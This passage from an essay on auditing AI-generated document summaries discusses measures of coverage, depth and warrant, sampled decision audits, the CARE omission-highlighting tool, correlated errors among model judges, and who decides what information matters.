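R is how much of the source a reader can reconstruct, U is whether the reader can safely act on the text, and C is the attention it takes to read. At first, shortening a summary raises its value, because C falls faster than R. Below some length, the text omits conditions that make its claims valid, and U drops sharply. That length depends on the reader and the question. The worker's 300 words may be plenty for deciding whether to open the filing but far too few for deciding whether to invest. Links keep a shorter summary usable, because the reader can follow them to the missing conditions.

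Spitale and Germani sketch these curves and don't measure them. What a tool could measure, they argue, are three properties that don't depend on the reader:

- **Coverage:** the share of the summary's claims that link to a source. This differs from coverage in the sense of how much important material a summary contains.
- **Depth:** the effort needed to get from a claim to the passage that supports it.
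- **Warrant:** whether that passage really does support the claim, which is where the models in Onweller and colleagues' tests did badly.

Spitale and Germani worry most about good summaries that are reused for another purpose. In a pipeline, a worker might condense a pump maker's 10-K to answer whether the company is growing, and save the result in a shared memory. Months later, another agent could use it to decide whether to invest. The summary was fine for the original question, so a check against that question would have passed it. Spitale and Germani call this a prediction, since nobody has yet tracked a machine-made summary from its first use to its last. A simple precaution is to store the question, the date and the length of the source with every summary.

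The proposal would make summaries much easier to check, but it would do little to expose a slanted selection, because all three properties describe claims that are in the summary. A worker that reported only growth, with a precise and accurate link for each figure, would score perfectly on all three. Measuring how much was removed doesn't help much either, because cutting 100,000 tokens to 300 words removes more than 99 percent of the filing whether or not the summary mentions the contract.

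### Whether auditing restores the reading cost

Checking every summary against its full source would defeat the purpose of using a summarizer, but a firm that handles many filings can audit a sample with much less reading. In the hypothetical audit of 200 filings, reading each one in full four times would make 800 readings. For a firm that handles 20,000 filings a year, that is about 4 percent of the reading needed for the orchestrator to read them all once. The firm would have to repeat the audit after changing a model or a prompt. A firm with only 200 filings a year might as well let the orchestrator read them all.

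Sometimes every summary needs a check, as in medicine. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a tool that highlights source sentences that are probably important and missing from a summary. They used sample documents to set its sensitivity so that, with 95 percent confidence, it would miss no more than 15 percent of a document's omissions on average. The tool highlighted 26 to 29 percent of the sentences in two shorter kinds of document. In three longer, more heavily condensed kinds, it highlighted 62 to 72 percent, which at the upper end saves a reader little compared with reading the whole source.

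A small trial with clinicians was more encouraging. Across 75 reviews, the share of omissions covered during review rose from 50.4 to 79.0 percent with the tool's help, and the reviews took no longer. The share that clinicians detected themselves rose only to 60.3 percent, so much of the benefit depended on the highlights. The guarantee holds only for documents like the samples, and it relies on GPT-5's labels, which sometimes differed from clinicians' judgments of what counted as an omission.

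The effort of reading the full source also matters less when many agents use the same summary. The commercial forecasting product in Lee and colleagues' study compares the decision based on a summary with the decision based on its full source, and sends the summary to the auditing agent if they differ. If the agent can't resolve the discrepancy, the product keeps the original document. Because this check requires processing the full source, it makes little sense for a summary that one agent will read once, but more sense for one that a hundred agents will use.

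### Whether auditors share the slant

If the auditor is also a language model, it may overlook the same things as the summarizer. Tests on other tasks suggest that adding more models may not help much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and the panel did not do meaningfully better than its best single judge.

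*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives a similar result for multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, so the vote discarded an available correct answer on about 14 percent of the questions.

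Neither study tested summaries, and missing a fact is a different error from choosing a wrong answer. But the legal result suggests a better use for a second model. When one model disagrees with the rest, the pipeline can check the source instead of accepting the majority answer.

A decision audit doesn't require a model to judge whether a summary is fair, but it can still miss a bias that the worker and the orchestrator share. Suppose both give too much weight to the beginning of a filing. The worker leaves out the customer note, and the orchestrator overlooks the same note when it reads the whole filing. The decisions match, so the audit finds no problem, even though neither decision accounts for the contract.

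Planted facts help here because the tester knows what should happen. The firm can put the contract note near the front of one copy of the filing and near the back of another, then compare the orchestrator's decisions from each full copy. A difference would reveal the orchestrator's own bias toward the front. It would also help to have a few experienced analysts decide from the full filings, since they may miss different things than the orchestrator does.

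### Who chooses what matters

Every audit needs a standard of importance, and none of the following three is neutral for every purpose. COVERAGE-TRACE lets whoever names the fact decide whether it is important, OmitEHR bases its standard on the habits of past clinicians, and a decision audit counts a fact as important if omitting it changes the receiver's decision.

General measures of summary quality aren't enough to audit a summarizer's influence. For *Information Satisfaction*, Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026) asked 20 volunteers to submit research questions from their own work and compare summaries written in reply. They then checked whether standard measures and two language-model judges agreed with the volunteers' preferences across 420 comparisons. Agreement ranged from −0.18 to 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Telling the judges about the reader's job and expertise didn't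 improve agreement.

Some of the measures failed much easier tests. When the researchers rebuilt a summary one sentence at a time, several measures based on word overlap scored the partial versions higher than the complete one. The two judges were Llama 3.3 70B and a 7-billion-parameter model, so current models might do better. Even a good judge would have to guess what a reader needs unless someone has stated it, and people with the same job can disagree about that. Two clinicians reviewed OmitEHR's candidate omissions, and of the 141 that at least one of them accepted, both accepted only 71.

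This objection rules out a universal audit, but not one for a stated purpose. A decision audit depends on a particular question, receiver and set of options, and the firm can write all of these down. It can also set explicit requirements. For example, it could require every summary of a 10-K to name any customer that accounts for more than 20 percent of revenue and give the date that customer's contract ends. Someone who thinks 10 percent would be a better threshold can see the rule, argue about it and change it.
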